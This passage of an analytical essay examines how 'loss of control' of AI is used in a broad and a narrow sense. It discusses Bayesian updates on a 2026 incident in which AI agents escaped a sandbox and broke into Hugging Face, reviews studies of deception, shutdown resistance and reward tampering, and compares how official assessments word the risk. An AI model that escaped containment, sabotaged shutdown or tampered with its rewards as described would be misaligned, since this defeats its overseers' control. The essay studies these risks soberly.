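However, they studied a simple control system and did not fully address systems with several agents, or AI that modifies its own training. They call it an open question whether the framework can apply to AGI or superintelligence, and say that there can be no evidence for this at present. The method therefore shows how to look for faults that small and large accidents might have in common, but it doesn't show that the faults behind today's accidents would lead to a takeover.

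### How much a contained incident should change the odds

A critic can accept everything so far and still object to how advocates use incidents. Even if the mechanism is the same, the critic can ask how much an incident that people stopped raises the probability of one that they can't stop. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the answer depends on.

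Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the world is heading for a severe loss of control (all figures in this example are invented). Then a contained incident happens. The person thinks such an incident was 90% likely if the world is heading for one, and 60% likely if it isn't.

Out of 1,000 worlds that fit this description, 50 are heading for a severe loss of control, and 45 of those have the incident. Of the 950 others, 570 have it too. So 615 worlds have the incident, and 45 of them are in serious trouble:

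0.05 × 0.90 ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7%

If the incident were only 20% likely in a world that isn't heading for disaster, it would occur in 190 of the 950 safer worlds, and the answer would be much higher:

0.05 × 0.90 ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.045 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 19%

Both calculations use the same incident and the same starting estimate, but they differ in how likely the incident would be in a world where things turn out fine. Someone who thinks that companies in a hurry will always build some leaky sandboxes should put that likelihood at something like 60% or higher, while someone who thinks that break-ins by AI agents would be rare unless developers were failing to control their systems should put it at something like 20%. If the incident were 90% likely whether or not things turn out fine, the estimate would stay at 5%.

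By these figures, even the larger update leaves an 81% chance that the world is not heading for a takeover, so an advocate can't treat the breach as proof that one is coming. A skeptic could dismiss a contained incident as evidence only if it was equally likely in both kinds of world.

People who start with different estimates will end up with different ones even if they agree about the incident. Hindustan Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That outcome is more extreme than some severe losses of control, but as an illustration, the smaller update would raise a starting estimate of 10% to about 14%, and one of 0.1% to only about 0.15%.

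The calculation so far leaves out the evidence that people contained the incident. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) gives one reason to worry more after the breach, that it came sooner and was more dramatic than expected. It also gives two reasons to worry less, that the cyber-defence, which the post describes as inferior, seemed to perform well and that apparently nobody was harmed. The post calls the net effect "indeterminate" and objects that few people pay attention to the reassuring reasons.

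Another invented example shows why the post is right about the net effect. Suppose people contain incidents without serious harm 70% of the time in a world heading for a severe loss of control and 90% of the time otherwise. Containing an incident would then lower the 7% estimate to about 6% and the 19% estimate to about 16%. If the 70% were 45%, the 7% estimate would fall to about 4%, and the whole episode would be mildly reassuring.

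People can also easily count similar incidents as if each were fresh evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. At that rate, applying the smaller update to each incident would raise a 5% estimate to about 75% after ten incidents, in less than a day. That would be valid only if the incidents were independent within each kind of world, but they share causes, such as similar training methods and the same few developers. The number of reports may also rise because people have started looking.

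A single vivid case can affect people in ways that these calculations don't capture. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the breach changed the mind of someone who had found arguments about AI risk intellectually convincing, but "deep down felt pretty skeptical" that extinction or serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. Such a person may be catching up with arguments they had already accepted. But how strongly an incident affects someone doesn't show how well it distinguishes a dangerous world from a safer one.

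### What experiments up to mid-2025 had established

Experiments might seem a better way to get these likelihoods than making them up. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of the evidence on eight properties that, according to threat models, a power-seeking AI would need to escape control. Uuk and one co-author work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

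For each study and property, three of the researchers separately judged whether the experiment measured the property, whether it covered all of the property, and whether the result would generalise beyond the experiment. They rated each criterion as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Any "insufficient" rating made the finding speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings made it "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the result, and mostly reasonable ratings made it "highly" plausible or implausible.

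The 19 studies produced 25 assessments because some covered several properties. The last two columns show what stricter or more generous raters might have concluded.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Strict raters | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
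| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that looked right in training) | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in its scoring) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
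| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The main weakness was realism, and no study received a "reasonable" rating for whether its results would generalise. Most of the deception experiments explicitly prompted or strongly guided the models. One of the self-preservation studies put 16 major models in crises where a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goals, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

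The experiment most relevant to the continuum view is a study of reward hacking by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. This is direct evidence that minor cheating can develop into a more serious kind. However, the series of environments was artificial, and tampering with a reward function is still far from escaping human control.

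Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight verdicts into a probability of losing control, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" so can't replace the invented percentages in the Bayesian example. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, but they still rated no property's evidence above "weakly plausible". They recommend sustained investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

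The review includes only studies collected up to August 2025, so it does not assess the incidents of 2026. In the Hugging Face breach, agents broke into a real company without anyone asking them to, which provides some of the realism that the experiments lacked. The breach is mainly evidence about reward hacking and deception. It provides much less evidence about whether an AI system could survive and copy itself without its developer's computers.

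### Whether containment will keep up

Small and large failures can share a mechanism without being equally likely. A saucepan fire and a city fire involve the same chemistry, but a city with good building codes and a fire brigade can have many saucepan fires and almost no city fires. AI containment might improve in the same way, partly because of the incidents. Hindustan Times cites reports that several US banks are restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. India's central bank had already proposed in June that the institutions it regulates should be able to override or deactivate their models. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail.

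Uuk and colleagues expect safeguards to fall behind unless people make a deliberate effort. They argue that capabilities research receives orders of magnitude more money than safety research, moves faster and meets less institutional resistance. These are reasons for concern, but they compare the inputs to the two kinds of research rather than the results. A good safeguard might cost far less than the capability it restrains, but some safeguards may be very hard to build. Russell told ERR Novaator that nobody can just pull the plug on a clever AI system, and that a working off switch would need a cryptographic code that the system could not crack, disable or evade by copying itself.

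People who worry about takeover also object that successful containment today is little evidence that more capable systems can be contained. ERR Novaator's summary of the interview says that agents have so far stolen information as naively as children robbing a bank, and that it is only a matter of time before they hide their tracks well enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how many similar incidents have gone unnoticed, and whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that some models might use such manipulation. According to Hindustan Times, the institute recorded 19 actions when it found models using social engineering, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

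If this objection is right, people would contain an incident involving today's agents almost as often in a dangerous world as in a safer one. The containment would then be almost no evidence about which world we are in, and the 7% in the example would stay at about 7%. One of the outside investigators of the breach went further in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

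The objection that today's systems are a poor guide to tomorrow's also creates a problem for the people who make it, because it applies to the systems' misbehaviour as well as their containment. Advocates need a reason to generalise from the misbehaviour but not the containment. The best available reason is that misaligned goals come from training methods that developers may keep using, whereas containment becomes harder as agents improve. That is plausible, but training methods can change, and defenders can use better AI too. An incident in which agents kept going despite a determined and well-informed attempt to stop them would be much stronger evidence than the July breach, which ended before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

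## How to tell a switch from a drift, and whether wording changes beliefs

People who see small and large failures of control as one continuum move between them openly, arguing that they share causes. Other writers move between them without an argument, sometimes because a summary or headline dropped a few words. A reader can usually tell which has happened by rewriting the text.

### The substitution test

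The test extends Shackel's method of replacing a term with its definition:

1. Mark every use of "loss of control" and of stand-ins such as "rogue" and "uncontrollable".
2. Beside each use, write the sense that the sentence needs if it is to be true, or at least to have the support that the author claims for it.
3. Rewrite the argument in the broad sense throughout, then in the narrow sense throughout. Check whether the conclusion follows from well-supported premises in either version.
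4. If it follows in neither, check whether the same speaker made both uses.
5. Check whether the speaker corrected people who took the stronger meaning.

The third step matters most. A text that uses both senses can still pass, because its conclusion may need only one of them. A text can also fail because the author left out a premise. For example, "Agents broke out of a sandbox in July, so humanity could soon lose control for good" does not follow in either sense, but it becomes a reasonable argument if the author adds that agents' ability to escape is improving faster than people's ability to contain them. A fair reader tries adding such a premise before alleging a switch. If the author accepts it, they can then debate whether it is true.

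The last two steps separate a switch from hedge drift. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey about AI, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The institute's report presented this as the probability of the rapid scenario. That stronger reading doesn't follow, because an expert can expect 23% of the panel to call progress rapid while being sure that those colleagues will be wrong. After critics objected, the institute went back to the original question's wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

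Some speakers make the test unnecessary by saying how severe a loss of control they mean. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Readers could take this to be about deleted files only if they left out "catastrophic and irreversible".

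### A condition that went missing

The web page for *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, opens with a two-sentence summary that defines loss of control as "a state in which an AI system diverges from authorized constraints". A few lines down, the executive summary calls this state hypothetical and also requires the system to diverge so far that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes.

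The condition makes a large difference. The agent that reportedly hacked a gym's booking system met the short definition but presumably not the full one, because the gym could reverse the booking and the user could switch off the agent. Even the full definition is milder than the narrow sense, since it requires only that the operator be helpless, and someone else might still be able to step in.

Hedge drift normally makes a claim bolder. Here the missing condition made the term cover more events, so it became easier to say that a loss of control had happened but harder to say that one would be a catastrophe. A reader might remember the short definition, agree that such things happen all the time, and then wrongly apply the report's national security warnings to all of them.

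The argument in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) mostly holds up. The report states that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". This claim requires the full definition, because the report also describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 trials, which plainly diverges from authorised constraints. However, its conclusion says that the implications of loss of control range from "isolated incidents with contained consequences" to far-reaching effects on human agency. The mild end of that range fits the short definition better, although on a charitable reading it could describe an operator who is powerless to stop a system that happens to do little damage.

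Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mainly recommend monitoring seven warning signs, including deception and resistance to shutdown. The recommendation follows from either sense of "loss of control". In the full sense, the argument is that no operator is yet known to have become helpless, but behaviour that could lead there has appeared, so people should watch for it. In the short sense, the argument is that AI systems already exceed their constraints, so people should track how often and how badly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are also careful about the stakes. They say that a 5% probability of the "worst-case" scenario would be enough to make loss of control a national priority, so that argument does not depend on the milder cases.

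The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with its own researchers, uses the term more loosely than their report does. The introduction keeps most of the full definition, but the interviewer then asks what loss of control "actually" looks like in 2026, as if it had begun. Mariami Tkeshelashvili replies that it is a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". Under the full definition, her answer would mean that operators are already becoming unable to stop their systems, but her report found no hard evidence of this. She therefore seems to have used the term in two senses within the same month.

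But she uses the milder sense to argue for monitoring, and that argument does not need the stronger one. She also discourages the stronger reading by saying in the same answer that loss of control in 2026 is not about robots taking over. Her co-author Steven Kelly, explaining why national security is at stake, describes AI systems that operate beyond human oversight and threaten people's ability to direct their own destiny. Someone who combined the two answers could conclude that this threat is already happening, though neither of them said so.

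Cutting a definition to fit a two-sentence summary means leaving something out, which is enough to explain the missing condition. Someone who wanted to hide the condition would probably not have left it elsewhere on the same page.

The test can show that a word's meaning switched, but rarely that anyone intended the switch. A careless author, an editor short of space and a deliberate deceiver can all produce the same words, as can an author who believes that small failures grow into large ones and thinks this too obvious to mention. Evidence of intention has to come from elsewhere, such as a draft in which someone discusses the change, or the way a speaker responds to correction. Someone who keeps using both senses after a critic has pointed out the problem is harder to excuse, though they may just think the critic is wrong.

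### Three questions about the end of humanity

Switches and drifts would hardly matter if small changes of wording did not affect what people think. Some of the best evidence that wording affects answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) presents the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals.

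AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All three therefore concern the narrow sense of losing control, or something worse, but they differ in cause or time period.

| What the question asked about | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Respondents in 2023 |
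|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

The answers about inability to control AI should not be higher than the answers about AI advances in general, because extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI is also extinction caused by AI advances. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways. The appendix to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which uses the same general question, mentions malicious use, such as terrorists making deadly pathogens with AI's help. A person who gives a 5% chance to extinction from AI advances in general can't coherently give a 10% chance to extinction from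 inability to control AI.

No individual respondent did this, because nobody saw more than one of the questions. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the groups should have given similar answers if the wording made no difference. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 3.2 percentage points between the 2023 means less than 1% of the time. The medians make the effect look bigger than it is, because people tend to give round numbers, and a few changed answers can then move a median from 5% to 10%.

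One explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Another is that the question about inability to control is ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken it to ask how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control AI, and they could coherently give a higher answer to that question.

Another question in the 2023 survey produced a gap in the other direction. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general question, even though "extremely bad" could include outcomes less severe than extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps dividing up 100% reminded respondents of other possible outcomes.

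Other groups can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the researchers first gave examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may protect them somewhat, but they still count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

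Even scholars who write about these effects can let a definition drift. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as an effect of framing, but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey had asked about every task, done better and more cheaply. A 69-year gap is much less surprising with the easier definition, so the error weakens the review's own point, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain from it.

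### The newer survey and the headlines

In September 2026, AI Impacts published its fourth survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. The wording had not changed, so something else must have raised the median. About a tenth of the invited researchers took part, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

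The three versions together had a mean of 18.2%, almost the same as the general question alone. This does not show that wording had stopped mattering, because pooling the 2023 answers gives about 16.6%, which is also close to that year's general figure. The higher answers about control and the lower ones about the next 100 years partly cancel out. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the same survey, gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, and includes both parts of the outcome when it describes the question.

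Earlier coverage had been less careful. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. These headlines left out disempowerment, which people might survive. But Grace and colleagues had also left it out of the heading for these results in their own paper, "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and journalists could have copied the stronger claim from there. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader takes some responsibility for other misunderstandings, about the survey's methods, and says the write-up of the 2022 survey was terse.

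Comparisons between separate surveys are much weaker evidence about the effect of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the general question at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The researchers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the original survey's respondents.

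Ordinary people seem to distinguish losing control of AI from being destroyed by it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 10% thought loss of control was likely without also thinking the destruction of humanity was.

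### Exaggeration in press releases and news

A study of health research suggests that drift often starts before journalists get involved. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the scientific paper it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the corresponding statement in the paper.

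| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were several times more likely to exaggerate if the press release had done so. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so overstating results may not get a university more attention.

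The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. With some findings, everyone who writes about them may be tempted to overstate the same point. Health research also differs from AI, where companies often announce their own results with no independent paper for comparison. But the study gives a reason to check the original press release or summary before blaming a journalist for a missing qualification. It also suggests that scientists who want to prevent drift should start with the documents their own institutions publish.

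### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Skeptics such as Richards and colleagues have worried that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how concerned people were about various risks.

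The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This supports the view of Swoboda and colleagues, and shows that a few headlines can change how concerned people say they are about catastrophe. However, worry isn't limited in the way that money, staff and parliamentary time are, so the experiments don't rule out competition for those resources.

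None of these studies measures whether the phrase "loss of control" itself misleads people. AI Impacts compared different questions about a permanent disaster and did not ask about contained incidents. Sumner and colleagues compared documents without asking readers what they believed. Hoes and Gilardi varied the whole story that people read, so they can't isolate the effect of using one term in two senses.

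A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the wording changes people's beliefs. Researchers could give three groups the same factual account of the Hugging Face breach. One version would call it a "loss of control", another would say that agents "exceeded their permissions", and the third would use "loss of control" with a note that the term includes incidents people stop. The researchers would then ask everyone how likely they think it is that humanity will permanently lose control of AI. If the phrase raised the estimates and the note brought them back down, critics would have good evidence that the phrase misleads people, and authors could prevent this simply by adding the note.

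## How two international assessments have used the term

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best way to check official wording is to read it closely. This matters more for the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's scientific panel than for most documents, because governments commission them as sources to rely on. Bengio helps to lead both, yet the Safety Report uses the narrow sense and the UN panel's September brief uses a broad one. Either sense can work if a document uses it consistently.

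### The Safety Report and the narrow sense

According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that the blogger miclchen wrote with the help of an AI model, the 2026 edition found that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The Korea Times reported the same finding.

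This finding fits only the narrow definition, under which it is a reasonable claim about what today's systems can do, though evidence could overturn it. Under the broad definition it would be false, because it would mean that current systems cannot act outside what their operators authorised, and Bengio and colleagues themselves recall a chatbot that threatened a user.

The two assessments' account of expert disagreement also fits the narrow meaning. Some experts doubt that AI could cause outcomes as bad as extinction, partly because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. This is a reason to doubt only a loss of control in the narrow sense, because an agent that monitoring catches has already exceeded its authority, which is a loss of control in the broad sense.

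The Safety Report keeps to the narrow sense even in its passages on present behaviour, which are the most likely to need a wider one. According to miclchen, the 2026 edition notes that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Someone using the EU Code's definition might count finding loopholes as a loss of control. The Safety Report treats it as a sign that systems are improving in ways that could matter later.

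The series began in May 2024 with an interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The 2025 edition distinguished three views of how likely the worst scenarios were. The 2026 edition instead contrasts experts who find them plausible with experts who don't, and gives the doubters' reasons. These reasons are useful because they show what evidence might change the doubters' minds. But "plausible" is vaguer than "likely", since two people could both call an outcome plausible while one puts its probability at 1% and the other at 40%.

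At a session in February 2026, the moderator asked Bengio what had changed since the previous edition. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he answered that AI agents can now work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight. Reduced oversight comes in degrees and is already happening, so it is closer to the broad sense of "loss of control" than to the narrow one his report uses. The narrow definition also leaves the report without a term for an event like the July breach, which happened five months after the session.

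### A term the UN panel used before defining it

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body's first assessment, came out in July 2026, before the public knew about the breach. It covers topics from crop forecasts to children's rights. The panel's 40 members explain what they mean by an AI agent, deception and evaluation awareness, and they define "epistemic erosion", the weakening of people's ability to tell truth from falsehood, more than once. But they use "loss of control" several times without defining it.

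| Where it appears | What the panel writes | Which sense fits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI models | Deception is "relevant to loss-of-control scenarios" | Probably narrow |
| AI agents | "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" | Broad |
| AI that writes AI code | Loss of control becomes more likely because future systems "might eventually outsmart humans" | Narrow |
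| Security, main takeaway | Loss of control is a prominent alignment risk, like bias, deception and sycophancy | Either |
| Security, key points | The same list, but with "loss of control of powerful AIs" | Probably narrow |
| Unequal access to AI | Countries may end up "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit" | Neither |

The last row concerns countries that depend on foreign companies for their AI, which can happen without an AI system doing anything wrong. The panel also writes that powerful open-source models are difficult to control, meaning that developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Both uses of "control" are ordinary, but they give the reader more meanings to distinguish.

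The passages on agents and on AI-written code are almost next to each other in the same list. The panel uses the term loosely in them but does not equivocate. It uses the first passage to argue that current oversight is inadequate and the second to argue that AI could speed up its own development, and neither conclusion depends on the other.

The section on security is more likely to mislead, because it lists loss of control alongside bias and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Bias and sycophancy affect people every day, and the panel links sycophancy to documented deaths. A reader could infer from the list that loss of control is equally well established, which is true only in the broad sense, or that it is about as serious as flattery. In the same sentence, the panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for its account of what alignment concerns are. That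 report uses the narrow sense, in which loss of control is the only item on the list that has never happened.

Towards the end, the panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and its use by terrorists to make biological weapons. Loss of control isn't among them. The omission makes sense if the panel meant the broad sense, because there is good evidence that agents sometimes violate instructions, but it is odd if the panel meant the narrow sense, since few questions about AI are more uncertain. The list contains only examples, so the panel hasn't claimed to be confident about areas it left out.

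Some second-hand evidence may help explain why the term appears without a definition. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, slides for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, reports Bengio as saying that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the environment. According to the slides, industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics both resisted more hypothetical topics, so the report would mention deception but leave out loss of control as a possible consequence. The slides date from May, and the July report did mention loss of control, so either the members relented or the remark described an early draft.

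Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This may be why the report leaves the term undefined, since forty people can agree more easily on a term that each can interpret differently than on a definition, though this is only a guess. Ressa expressed the broad sense more clearly than the report did when she summed up one of its conclusions as "control is not guaranteed" and said that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions.

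### The brief on the breach

By September, when the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, it had defined "loss of control" and had a second term, "severe" loss of control, for the worst cases. This distinction is sensible in principle. The brief is an advance unedited version, so its wording may change.

The separation works best where the panel states what it is and isn't predicting. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), the brief distinguishes what the breach shows from what might happen later. The brief does not predict severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, which guards against both the advocate's mistake and the skeptic's.

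The panel also argues that small failures are connected to large ones, and this argument, though open to dispute, does not depend on shifting between meanings of "loss of control." In a passage of the brief that Common Dreams quotes, the panel distinguishes a system that makes mistakes from one whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's. Making a system more competent tends to reduce the first problem but can worsen the second, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

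The separation is less clear where the panel writes "loss of control" without the adjective. The headline is about risk factors for loss of control, and the UN panel's web page for the brief describes the breach as an unusually clear warning of "one possible route" to losing control. Both phrases imply that people did not lose control in July. But by the panel's own definition they arguably did, since the agents repeatedly got out of their sandbox.

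The panel could resolve this by saying either that the breach was a loss of control but not a severe one, or that it was not a loss of control, perhaps because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point. Neither the press release nor the web page takes either position or explains how bad a loss of control must be to count as "severe". In the headline, "loss of control" therefore seems to mean something worse than it does in the definition a few paragraphs below.

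Bengio's statement in the press release has the same difficulty. He says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it could lead to loss of control, and that all three came together this summer. If he means loss of control in the broad sense, these conditions describe it more than they lead to it. If he means the severe kind, it matters which goal the system is capable of pursuing. The agents were capable of cheating on a test and breaking into a company, but that doesn't show they could have survived without OpenAI's computers.

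The press release's subheading is milder than the text beneath it, which is unusual because press releases usually put their boldest claims near the top. The subheading says that halting the incident is no assurance that humans "will keep control of more capable systems", which suggests that they have control now. The text says that the incident offers no assurance that humans can reliably keep agents under control "today".

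The word "severe" therefore matters, because without it the panel would be declining to predict something that has arguably already happened under the panel's own definition.

### Moving between the two bodies

The Safety Report said in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The UN press release said in September that a system with the necessary capability now existed. Bengio put his name to both statements, and a reader could easily conclude that AI crossed a threshold in those seven months and can now escape permanently.

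That doesn't follow, because the agents in July needed far less capability for what they did than a system would need to stay outside anyone's control. The reader would be right that something had changed. Models improved during those months, and a real break-in is better evidence than most experiments. But only the first statement is about the narrow event, so the two together can't show how close AI has come to it.

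A reader who learns the UN panel's definition first and then opens the Safety Report can make a different mistake. The report includes experts who consider the worst outcomes of losing control implausible. The reader may think these experts are denying an incident that OpenAI has described in detail, when they only doubt that such incidents will end in catastrophe.

The worst mistake is to combine the two definitions. People arguably lost control of AI in July under the UN panel's definition, while under the Safety Report's, a loss of control leaves no clear way to regain it. A careless writer could cite these two assessments, both led by Bengio, to conclude that humanity has already lost control of AI permanently. Neither body has claimed this, and it is false, since OpenAI switched the agents off.

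None of this shows that Bengio is inconsistent. The two bodies have different members and tasks, and he can't impose a definition on either. A term that can apply to incidents is necessary in a brief about one incident but not in a survey of future risks.

### What reporters kept

The press had called the breach a loss of control well before the UN panel wrote about it. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* described it as "the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system to date". The article uses the term in the broad sense, and it is less ambiguous than the panel's headline because it is about a particular company and its models.

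The UN's news service covered the brief when it came out, in an article that appears on Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Hindustan Times also reported on it early, in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The table compares six points from the panel's own publications with their coverage in these two articles and the one in Common Dreams.

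| What the panel published | Global Issues (UN News) | Hindustan Times | Common Dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad definition of loss of control | Turned into a fear about the future | Kept, with a comment added | Left out |
| No prediction of severe loss of control | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Stopping the breach gives no assurance about control | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| Poor security practice is the immediate lesson | Kept | Mostly lost | Partly kept, as a list of failed safeguards |
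| A review of options without recommendations | The panel "called" for safeguards to be adapted | The UN "called for a comprehensive review" | Left out |
| AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security | Left out | It "must" be treated as one | Left out |

All three articles leave out the caveat about severe loss of control, with varying effects. Common Dreams also omits the definition, so its readers see "loss of control" only in the brief's title and Bengio's statement, and have to work out the meaning themselves. But the article quotes the brief at length, including its list of what went wrong with network isolation, credentials, monitoring and response. A reader would understand fairly well what happened in July but learn little about what the panel thinks could happen later.

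UN News made the most consequential change to the definition by dropping the word "reliably" and adding "one day". It writes that the breach made people afraid of losing, "one day", the ability to steer, constrain or stop AI. The panel was defining a situation that can arise with a single system at any time, and "reliably" made its standard easier to meet. The UN News wording is much nearer to the narrow sense. The article also explains misalignment as agents acting "in a similar way to a threat", which does not help readers understand the term, and dates the hack of Hugging Face to between May and July, although the intrusion took three days.

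Hindustan Times, by contrast, makes the definition sound milder. It reports the definition almost word for word, but introduces it "not as a sci-fi doomsday scenario, but as a practical threshold". The first half of that phrase is the newspaper's addition. It helps keep readers from assuming the worst, but it isn't quite right, because an AI system that nobody could ever stop would also meet the definition. Later in the article, Amodei warns of losing control of AI systems and of a swarm that could take over the internet. By then, readers have been told that "loss of control" doesn't mean doomsday, but not whether Amodei is using the term in the panel's sense.

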